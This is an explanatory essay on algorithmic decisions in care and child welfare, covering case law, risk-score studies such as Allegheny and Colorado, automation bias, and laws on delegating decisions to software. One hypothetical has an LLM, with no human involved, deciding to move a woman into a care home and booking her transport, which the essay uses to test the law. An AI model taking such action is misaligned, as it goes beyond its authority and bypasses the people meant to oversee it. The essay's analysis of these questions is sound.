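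*R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010) concerned an older woman with serious health problems who challenged her council's use of a formula to set her care budget. The Court of Appeal held that the council could lawfully use the formula as a starting point, but had to explain its final figure well enough for her to judge whether the money would buy the services she needed. The court said that a list of the services, with the time assumed for each and the hourly cost, would have been adequate.

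The Supreme Court considered the same kind of formula in *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012). The council had offered a severely disabled young man about £85,000 a year, and he lost his challenge. Lord Wilson accepted that the council could start with a rough figure from a formula, but said that it then had to cost the necessary services in reasonable detail to see whether the figure was too high, too low or about right.

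If Mrs Hale's points came to £12,000 a year, the social worker would still have to draw up a plan, perhaps with three visits a day and an alarm, and work out its cost. If the plan cost £14,500 and the council could not meet her eligible needs for less, it would have to raise the budget. This makes the formula's mistakes less dangerous, because each one should show up as a gap between the two figures. In Australia, the assessor instead learns the level first and then writes a plan to fit it, so a level that is too low leads to a smaller plan, with no gap to reveal the mistake.

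This protection takes time, since somebody has to price every plan, and it brings back some of the inconsistency that Pugh complained of. It can also fail. If a social worker needs a panel's approval to exceed the indicative £12,000, and the panel usually refuses, she will learn to keep her plans within that sum. Lucy Series and Luke Clements, legal scholars who collected councils' figures through freedom of information requests, argued in 2013 that indicative budgets were often a poor guide to what people's care would cost. That would be tolerable if staff treated the budget as a rough first estimate, but not if they treated it as a limit.

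The courts' distinction therefore depends on how a council uses its formula as well as how it describes it. A council that calls its formula indicative should be able to say how often final budgets differ from the formula's figure, and in which direction. If they never differ, the formula is binding in practice. If final budgets are 30 per cent higher on average, the formula sets budgets too low and the council is relying on people to argue for more.

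### How a budget gets into a formula

A points total describes Mrs Hale's needs, but converting it into money requires a price per point, which a council can't work out from her needs alone. Councils have commonly set the price by scoring a sample of people they already support and comparing the points with what they spend on them. Suppose a council has £10 million for 1,000 people who average 50 points each. That makes 50,000 points at £200 each, so Mrs Hale gets £12,000 for her 60 points. The next year the council cuts the budget by 5 per cent and lowers the price to £190. She now gets £11,400, although her needs and points are the same and nobody has decided that she can manage with less.

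Officials can cut care in a system of levels by raising a threshold. If level 4 began at 52 points instead of 50, people with 50 or 51 would drop to level 3, and the change would look like a technical adjustment. Members of Parliament would question a minister who announced a cut to home care, but they may not question a new threshold unless the rules are public and somebody reads them closely.

It is not known whether the Australian government set its thresholds to save money. The Hindustan Times article argues that the algorithm may systematically give less than experts would, and Head Topics reports that senators think it often underestimates need, but neither gives a measured difference. Rae says that the government has roughly doubled the aged care budget since 2022, to A$44 billion, and blames the programme's underspending on providers being slow to expand. If he is right about the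 providers, some people would struggle to use a higher level of funding even if they got it. The department says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it more fairly. A government is entitled to ration care, and a published formula may be a more honest way to do it than leaving each assessor to guess how generous to be.

The queue also rations care. On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. Figures from earlier in the year showed that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for funding. Many were old and ill enough to have died anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many deaths the delay caused. But they spent their last months without the care the government had agreed they needed. An override would not shorten this queue. If the government kept total spending the same, there would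 be less money for the people still waiting each time an assessor moved someone up a level, and supporters of an override should openly accept that trade-off.

An override or an indicative budget can keep the assessor's judgement of need separate from the formula's result. An English social worker can record that Mrs Hale needs care costing £14,500 and that the formula allowed £12,000. Her daughter then knows that there is a £2,500 gap, which the council has to justify or fill. Under the Australian rules, the official record lists Mrs Hale at level 3. An assessor who thinks she needs level 4 can write that in the free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them.

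## Does a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

Letting Australian assessors overrule the funding formula would help only if they can tell when it is wrong. Mrs Hale's social worker likewise needs to be able to tell when a computed score, summary or recommendation she receives is wrong.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a screening tool gives Mrs Hale a 4 per cent risk of serious harm at home because nobody recorded the night she spent on the kitchen floor. Her social worker can notice that the figure looks too low, because Mrs Hale's daughter has told her about that night. A manager with only the file would have only the information the tool used, and so no reason to object. To correct the mistake, the social worker also needs time to look into it and the authority to change the result.

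She also has to be able to use that authority without being penalised for it. She can blame the score if she follows it and Mrs Hale comes to harm, but she has to defend herself alone if she departs from it and is wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility, and that many lack the time, context or skills to do more than "rubber stamp" it.

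Even a reviewer who has all this may defer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The social worker might do nothing because the tool raised no alarm (an omission error), or move Mrs Hale because of a false alarm (a commission error). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research in which time pressure and complex tasks made automation bias worse, while having to answer for the decision reduced it. People can also ignore a useful tool after seeing it make a mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

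Selective adherence means following a tool's advice only when it confirms what one already thinks. A social worker who is anxious about falls might quote a high score in her report as objective evidence, but dismiss a low one because the tool doesn't account for the state of the client's kitchen floor. Each response looks reasonable on its own, and only a record of many cases would show that she always chooses caution.

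### The Allegheny tool

The best field evidence comes from child protection, where workers have used risk scores for a decade. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone phones to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but lets the county decide whether to investigate most reports of neglect.

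The screener hears the caller's account and can look up the family in the county's records, which contain hundreds of facts about past contact with child welfare, the courts and other services. The tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, one model estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care, and another estimated how likely a further report was. The screener saw the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still decide against investigating if a supervisor approved.

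Like the models tested in English councils, the tool predicts what the authorities will do rather than how much danger a child is in. The county's Department of Human Services says the tool now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). A screener may therefore have a good reason to depart from an accurate score, for example if an investigator visited the family last month.

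### When the screen showed the wrong score

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had been feeding wrong information into the models. Database searches sometimes returned zero when a family did have a history, so screeners saw wrong scores, though most of the errors were small. This gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how screeners responded to wrong scores, since no ethics committee would let researchers show false scores to people deciding about real children. They recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions in 11,802 discretionary referrals up to December 2017.

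The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 per cent of referrals both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more families with high scores and fewer with low ones. They did not always follow it, however. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

They were better at correcting scores that understated the risk to a child than scores that overstated it. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those that should have had a higher score, against about 30 per cent of the rest. But in the same range, they were no less likely to investigate a family whose score should have been lower, so families with inflated scores often went through investigations they might not have needed.

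These results are encouraging, but the correct score is only a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it wasn't necessarily right. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators did next. In the same range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and for about 15 per cent of the others. That supports the screeners' judgement, although the investigators worked for the same agency and may have shared its assumptions.

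The screeners may not have noticed any errors. They could have reached the right answer by listening to the call and reading the records, as they had done before the tool existed. This protected individual children but did not reveal the software's fault. It also depended on skills that new recruits might never develop if they saw a score on the screen from the start. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this worry, but their data ends too early to settle it.

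### Racial disparities with and without the workers

In the first results of a related study, published in 2022, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues calculated that if the Allegheny tool had decided by itself, the county would have investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With workers using the tool to decide, the gap was 9 points. County staff then told the researchers that the county used a different dataset and different rules for excluding cases, and sent them new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report the corrected figures for discretionary referrals in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

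| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up, but the workers reduced the disparity only in comparison with a policy that the county never adopted. The gap hardly changed from their own earlier decisions. The hypothetical policy would have investigated every child the tool classed as high risk, or 58 per cent of all the children. That is more than the workers investigated, and investigating more children can widen a gap measured in percentage points. The larger total doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because the relative gap was wider too. Black children would have been 36 per cent more likely than white children to be investigated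 under the tool alone, compared with 16 per cent more likely when workers decided.

In the first analysis, the tool's decisions were right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers' for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the workers were slightly more accurate, at 50.4 per cent to the tool's 48.4. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was more accurate. They add that scoring workers on how well they predict foster care judges them on something they were not trying to do.

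The county's own evaluators, from Stanford University, compared the period before the tool with the 17 months from October 2019, adjusting for differences between the children. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32 per cent, but that this change was not statistically significant. The later period also included the start of the pandemic and other policy changes. The share of investigated children for whom the county opened a case fell by a fifth, but it fell almost as much for reports on which nobody used the tool.

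### A randomised trial

A randomized trial avoids the problem of other things changing at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one that covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of foster care, but only for families chosen at random. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the model lacked.

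Grimon and Mills then tracked the children through statewide hospital records. The group without scores had about 17 injury admissions for every 100 children, and the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer. The p-value was 0.068, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent limit for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, a difference just within that limit (p = 0.046).

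The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the method of combining them. Most other methods gave similar results, and the weakest result had a p-value of 0.10. The most striking result was that the share of children with the most extreme hospital records fell from about 15 in every 1,000 to 6, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance either. Removals and further reports showed no clear change. The trial is fairly good evidence that the score helped, but another county should repeat it before anyone relies on the size of the benefit.

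Teams with the score became better at choosing whom to leave alone, as the children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of the worrying hospital visits. Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more families, or more of the families with high scores. In their notes, they mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what was happening now. The benefit was mostly in complicated cases, including those with uncertainty in the notes.

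The trial tested whether giving workers a score improves their decisions. It could not test whether they do better than the score alone, because that would need a third group in which the score decided, and state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had chosen the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured it. Workers with the score did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. In their abstract, Grimon and Mills state more confidently that workers and the algorithm together would outperform automation.

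They have also withdrawn the claim, made in earlier drafts, that health disparities between groups of children fell by a highly statistically significant amount. That result came from an error in how a statistical command handled the data. The current estimates still point to smaller disparities, but the reduction is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Allegheny County's 2023 summary lists the Colorado result as significant. The people who built both counties' tools also lead the research programme that includes the trial, which is another reason to want other researchers to repeat it.

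Workers elsewhere seem to use such scores even more selectively. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, which had introduced a similar tool. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too much on old records or missed the context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. These are sound criticisms of this kind of tool, but anyone who wants to dismiss a particular score can also make them, and it is impossible to tell from the transcripts how often the caseworkers were right.

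### What agencies did with the tools

By 2021, 26 American states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). Illinois ended its programme in 2017, and Oregon dropped its tool in 2022 amid concern about racial bias. *The Number that Knocks* (Project Milk Carton, 2026), a self-published newsletter hostile to these systems, draws on the *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting of what went wrong in Illinois. The software rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury, while some children who died had no high score. No team of reviewers could have properly investigated that many supposed emergencies.

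Allegheny County still uses its tool. *Incident 502*, an entry in a public database of AI failures, records the ACLU's finding that households with disabled residents got higher scores. A screener would struggle to notice this pattern because she sees one family at a time and each score may look plausible. The federal Administration for Children and Families (2026) has put $6 million into new pilots. StateScoop reports that ten jurisdictions will each get about $600,000 for three-year projects, expected to start on 30 September 2026, and that some will use models to sort hotline calls.

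New York City's child protection agency used one algorithm in 2018 and now uses six. According to Defector's sharply critical article *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*, the agency argues that the algorithms need no public oversight because they only decide which cases staff look at first. But reviewers cannot correct a family's score if they never see the case.

### The case against relying on review

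The legal scholar Ben Green expected agencies to use this sort of argument. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for a person to check or control a government algorithm's results. He writes that the great majority of research suggests people can't reliably do this checking. He also argues that because the policies assume they can, agencies feel safe adopting tools they should have rejected, and then blame front-line staff for the tools' mistakes.

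Experiments with officials give a more mixed picture than the first criticism suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias in that sense. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. Civil servants did not show this selective adherence. They took part shortly after a national scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert, and if so, the effect may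 wear off.

Recent tests with LLMs are less reassuring. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had had 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of the doctors got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent for their diagnoses, compared with 85 per cent for those who got only sound suggestions. The trial shows that the doctors failed to catch many of the errors, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better on their own, because it had no group working without the LLM.

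In another 2025 experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Without advice, the participants chose applicants of different races equally often. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one race, they chose applicants of that race up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, and their choices did not affect real hiring.

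The participants in these two experiments could check the advice against little except the same page of information. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account, the original records and years of experience working without a score, and the Colorado teams could also argue with one another. Those differences probably explain much of the gap between the findings, although the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. If that explanation is right, Mrs Hale's social worker is well placed to question a fall score, but a manager who receives only an LLM's summary of the case is not.

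Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of review works before it adopts a tool. A council could collect some of this evidence by including cases with known errors in a training exercise and counting how many errors its staff catch. It would also have to include correct results and count how many of those staff overturn, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

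### When review adds more errors than it removes

In this invented example, a formula sets the level of care for 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers check every case and correct 40 of the errors. They also overturn 45 of the 900 correct results, because a case looked unusual or a relative was persuasive. That leaves 60 old errors and 45 new ones. The council has paid for 1,000 reviews and now has 105 errors instead of 100, even though its reviewers kept 95 per cent of the formula's correct results.

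When sound results outnumber errors by nine to one, reviewers can spoil more results than they correct, even if they spoil only a small share. If the formula is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors and spoil a share *s* of its sound results, review reduces the number of errors only when *ce* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*). With *c* at 40 per cent and *s* at 5 per cent, the formula has to be wrong in more than about 11 per cent of cases for review to help. In 1,000 cases, these reviewers would reduce 200 errors to 160, but they would increase 50 errors to about 78. A council that improves its software therefore can't assume that its existing review is still worthwhile.

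Several changes would make review worthwhile in the original example.

| Change | Errors corrected | Sound results spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Reviewers spoil 2% of sound results instead of 5% | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| Reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| A second person must approve each change | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| Reviewers see only 200 cases, containing 60 of the errors | 24 | 7 | 83 |

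Reviewers might wrongly change fewer correct results if they had to write down which fact the formula left out. They might catch more errors if they had met the person, or made their own assessment before seeing the result. In the fourth row, the second person stops 30 of the 45 bad changes but also 10 of the 40 good ones. Requiring a second person's signature can deter reviewers from changing results at all, although the Allegheny screeners still left about a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated.

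The approach in the last row saves the most work, since reviewers have a fifth as many cases and could spend five times as long on each. The approach depends on finding the cases where errors are most common. These might include people just below a cut-off, those with a rare condition or missing records, and anyone whose family or assessor objects. The 40 errors in the other 800 cases would go unreviewed, including errors affecting people who have nobody to object for them.

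### Errors that are rare and severe

All these totals count a woman who gets one visit a week too few the same as a woman who can't get out of bed and is left alone every night. Suppose that 5 of the formula's 100 errors are severe, like the second woman's, and the rest are mild. Severe errors are often easier to see, so the reviewers catch 4 of them and 36 of the mild ones, and all 45 of their own mistakes are mild. The total is still 105, but only one of those errors is severe. If a severe error does as much harm as 20 mild ones, review reduces the harm from 195 to 124. Review would still reduce the harm if a severe error were only two and a half times as bad as a mild one.

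People can recognize a result that makes no sense even when the formula is more accurate than they are overall, and this is the best argument for keeping a right to override it. When the algorithm cut Tammy Dobbs's hours for no apparent reason, her Arkansas assessor needed only to see that the result was wrong and be able to stop it. Assessors who override only results like that will also spoil far fewer sound ones than assessors who decide every case afresh.

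The argument fails if reviewers also make severe mistakes. If 4 of the 45 correct results they wrongly change become severe errors, there are again 5 severe errors, and the 5 extra mild ones make review harmful overall. A reviewer might make a severe error out of anxiety, by sending someone to a care home who would have managed well at home, or under pressure to save money, by cutting night care. A council could let a reviewer add hours on her own but require a second opinion before she removes any or recommends a move. It would then spend more on care, and some of the extra money would go to people whose original level was right.

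## What does the law allow public bodies to delegate?

Suppose the council stops using reviewers and lets an LLM decide. The program reads Mrs Hale's file, decides that she should move into a care home, emails the reasons to her daughter and books the transport. No employee has considered the case. Under some laws, whether this is lawful depends on what the people involved believe; under others, it depends on how the program used her data. One recent Australian law allows a computer's output to count as an official's judgement.

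### Protection for people who hold a belief

The Mental Capacity Act does not mention software and addresses delegation to it only indirectly, through liability. Moving an adult without her consent is normally a civil wrong and can be a crime, and Mrs Hale can't consent. Section 5 treats the people who move her as if she had been able to consent and had done so, but only if they reasonably believe that she lacks capacity and that the move is in her best interests. They remain liable for negligence, such as dropping her on the stairs.

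The words "having complied" in section 4(9) mean that a reasonable belief is not enough if nobody followed the earlier steps, such as consulting people and helping the person concerned take part.

The driver and the manager who set the system up are among those who need protection from being sued, since the program itself cannot be sued. The driver may have a fair case. He normally relies on a social worker's word that everything was done properly, and he could rely on a letter from the council in the same way. The manager knows that nobody spoke to Mrs Hale, so he has not complied with the earlier steps, even if the program's excellent record gives him grounds for thinking the care home is best for her. The English courts do not seem to have ruled on a case like this, but it is hard to see what defence he would have.

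The neighbour could ask the Court of Protection to look at the case, and the court would make its own decision. Mrs Hale could also claim compensation. But when an authority detains someone unlawfully, English courts award only nominal damages if it would still have detained them had it followed the rules. The council might therefore have to pay her very little if the same approach applied here and a proper process would also have led to the care home.

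### Who may use a council's powers

The council also needs a legal power to let a program act for it. Under the Local Government Act 1972, it can act through a committee, an officer or another council. The Care Act 2014 lets it authorise another "person", which can include a company, to carry out most of its adult care functions. Neither Act mentions computers. For benefits, however, the Social Security Act 1998 explicitly allows a computer to make decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. This suggests that a council would need similar wording before software could decide for it. The council might argue that an officer makes the decision and uses the computer only for calculations. That is reasonable when the decision requires no judgement, but choosing where Mrs Hale lives is mostly a matter of judgement.

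When the law gives a public body discretion, the body must not adopt a rule and refuse to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the ministry would not pay grants for items costing less than £25. This excluded the company's gas cylinders, which cost about £20 each, although it had spent over £4 million on them. The House of Lords upheld the rule because officials may have a policy as long as they will listen to anyone with something new to say.

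*Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970) is closer to Mrs Hale's case. The housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court overturned the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. A social worker who always follows a risk score is in much the same position as the housing minister, even if she signs every form herself.

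The rule against fettering discretion applies only where the law gives officials discretion. The law requires officials in Australia's home-care programme to adopt the algorithm's result, so following it does not breach the rule.

### Does a decision need a mind?

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer typed details into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering a payout figure of about A$839,000, which appeared to include the interest. He paid it. The tax office then asked for more interest and argued that nobody had decided to waive it.

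Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion that nobody had reached, so it did not bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to agencies' growing use of automated systems, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable reader would take to be a decision. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

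English courts don't have to follow *Pintarich*, and either view could help or harm Mrs Hale. On the majority's view, the council could not treat the program's letter as a decision to move her. But if the letter had promised her a night carer, the council could have withdrawn the promise by explaining that nobody had thought about it. Kerr's view would help her hold the council to its promise, but it would also mean that an authority can decide something important about her without anyone considering it. His approach seems better suited to promises that people have relied on. It is less suited to best-interests decisions, because section 4 separately requires someone to believe that the decision is in the person's best interests.

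### When a score is the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Mrs Hale as the person whose data the program used. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

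An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender had turned her down. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender would have been unable to.

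The ruling could also cover a company that sells fall-risk scores to care authorities. If a funding panel follows the score in 98 of 100 cases, the company may be making automated decisions, whether or not it intends to. The company has a much better defence if the panel often departs from the score and records why. Those records would therefore be useful legal evidence as well as a way to find errors.

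In February 2025 the court ruled on what explanation people are owed. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The judges held that she was entitled to understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Mrs Hale could then learn, for example, that without the fall recorded in March her score would have been below the panel's threshold. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, as Idaho did about its care budgets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

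### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. These lift the general prohibition for most kinds of data, so an organisation may make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about each decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

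Parliament kept a stricter rule for health data and other sensitive information. Software alone may not make a significant decision that relies even partly on such data unless the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it. In the last two cases, there must also be a substantial public interest. Almost any file about Mrs Hale's care contains health data, so this is the rule that matters to the council.

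The council would struggle to meet this requirement. Mrs Hale probably can't give explicit consent. Councils usually justify using health data by saying they need it to provide care, but that is not one of the exceptions. The council would have to find a law that authorises the automated decision, but the Mental Capacity Act protects only people who act on a reasonable belief. A council might do better with a decision about funding, where it could rely on its duties under the Care Act.

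The strict rule applies only if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The 2025 Act does not fully define this phrase, but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts. In guidance on the older rule, European regulators asked whether the reviewer had the authority and competence to change the result. The Allegheny screeners' experience suggests that a reviewer also needs information the software lacks. A manager who could overrule the LLM but has read only its summary should probably not count as meaningfully involved.

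UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it. A council could therefore argue that a score is only an input, even if its panel rarely departs from the score. The wording about profiling helps somewhat to answer that argument, but until a court or minister clarifies it, councils have little guidance on how much human involvement is enough.

The move could comply with data-protection law and still be unlawful under the Mental Capacity Act. A manager who spent an hour with Mrs Hale's file and then agreed with the program might well be meaningfully involved in the decision. But if nobody had spoken to the neighbour, the council could still have failed in its duty to consult.

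### Which care systems are high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply within the UK, regulates AI systems and the organisations that supply and use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, or whether to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A model that estimates Mrs Hale's need in order to set her hours of care would be on the list. A model that only advises on where she should live might not be, unless its answer also determined what the authority would pay for. This gap is odd, because she could lose her home if the answer were wrong. Medical software can count as high-risk by a separate route.

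A supplier can avoid the high-risk category if its tool performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption might cover a program that sorts letters into folders, but it never covers a tool that profiles people.

The Act also defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A points formula like Australia's would therefore probably fall outside it. The exclusion makes sense for a law aimed at models that nobody can inspect, but it leaves out rule-based software whose faults can also be hard to find. It took a lawsuit to find the fault in the rule-based code that cut Tammy Dobbs's care in Arkansas.

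The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act mentions the danger of automation bias. The public body using the system must have people with suitable training and authority oversee it. Before first using the system, the public body must also assess which groups of people the system could harm, and what the body would do if that happened.

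Someone who believes that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. This right is wider in one respect than the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applies even if a human made the final decision.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification of systems, so it is unlikely to help many people before then. Until then, care recipients in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

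### Australia's "evaluative determinations"

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities and costs over A$50 billion a year. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill to slow the scheme's cost growth and reduce fraud. One part of the bill lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to take official action. According to Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), this includes making "evaluative determinations", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

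A program does not form the state of mind the *Pintarich* majority required, so the law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action. That should prevent the agency from disowning a computer's decision by arguing that nobody made it.

Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a decision tree, called a standard operating procedure instrument. In the memorandum's example, the answer is always yes if circumstance A, B, C or D is present, and always no if E, F, G or H is. A human decides any case that fits none of them. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to check. For instance, a program could approve a cheap piece of equipment if it is on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

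Someone still makes the judgement, but in advance and for everybody. Referring cases that don't fit is a sensible but partial answer to the worry about fettering. If someone's circumstances match E but also include an unusual fact that the tree doesn't test for, the program will refuse them without referring the case to anyone.

The government's best argument is that the agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, many of them already with the help of computers, and could not check them all by hand. Most of the sections that the bill opened to automation concern claims, payments and prices. A computer should check whether a claim would exceed the limit in someone's plan. The government also argued that software would sort supports into categories more consistently.

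The list of sections goes further than that argument does. It includes section 33, which governs what goes into the older type of support plan. The memorandum justifies including it by the need to sort supports into groups, but the list doesn't limit programs to sorting. The minister can also add sections, but Parliament can veto the additions. The government left out the sections on its new planning system because it had not yet worked out how far to automate them.

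### What the critics wanted

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, supported some automation but considered the bill's breadth unprecedented in Australian law. They imagined a benefit for everyone whom a database lists as a citizen, which a computer can check as well as a clerk can. If the benefit were only for citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, a person would have to judge that risk. They wanted Parliament to keep discretion with humans unless automating it would clearly benefit the person affected. They also wanted Parliament to remove the minister's power to add sections, which could in theory lead to the whole scheme being automated.

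They noted that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised one includes approving equipment, which would fit their exception, but it still covers the use of programs to refuse claims. Letting software approve claims but requiring a human to refuse them would be slower and probably more expensive, but it would protect people from wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt them most.

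The critics were equally worried about how people would get mistakes corrected. Only the chief executive can replace a program's decision with a better one, and the chief executive cannot delegate that power. Brennan and colleagues expected a backlog, and pointed out that nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. The government replied that people keep whatever rights of review they would have had if a human had decided. That is a substantial safeguard for decisions that carry such rights, but the bill created no review rights for other decisions.

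Brennan and colleagues also feared that rules planned for the new system would weaken review by the independent tribunal. The assessment of someone's needs would be only an "input" to the plan, so the tribunal could order another assessment with the same tool but could not change the plan itself. This would make the right of review much less useful.

New Zealand chose a narrower rule that spring. Its new welfare law will automate decisions that are straightforward and "do not require discretion", according to the government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). This limit is easier to defend, though officials can make almost any decision straightforward by writing stricter rules for it.

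### What became of the bill

The bill received royal assent on 20 August (abilityNEWS, 2026), and the automation powers took effect a week later. On 1 July the lower house had added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). People with Disability Australia discussed an amendment to prohibit automated decisions (*National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026), but Parliament did not adopt a ban. None of the Senate's amendments of 18 August concerns automation (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026).

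Australia still has no general law on how its agencies may automate decisions. A royal commission called for one in 2023 after the Robodebt scandal, in which the government used an automated system to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. Parliament had already been authorising decisions by computer one law at a time, and by 2024 there were 46 such provisions, many without any safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a common framework, but Brennan and colleagues complained in May 2026 that the consultation had produced no results.

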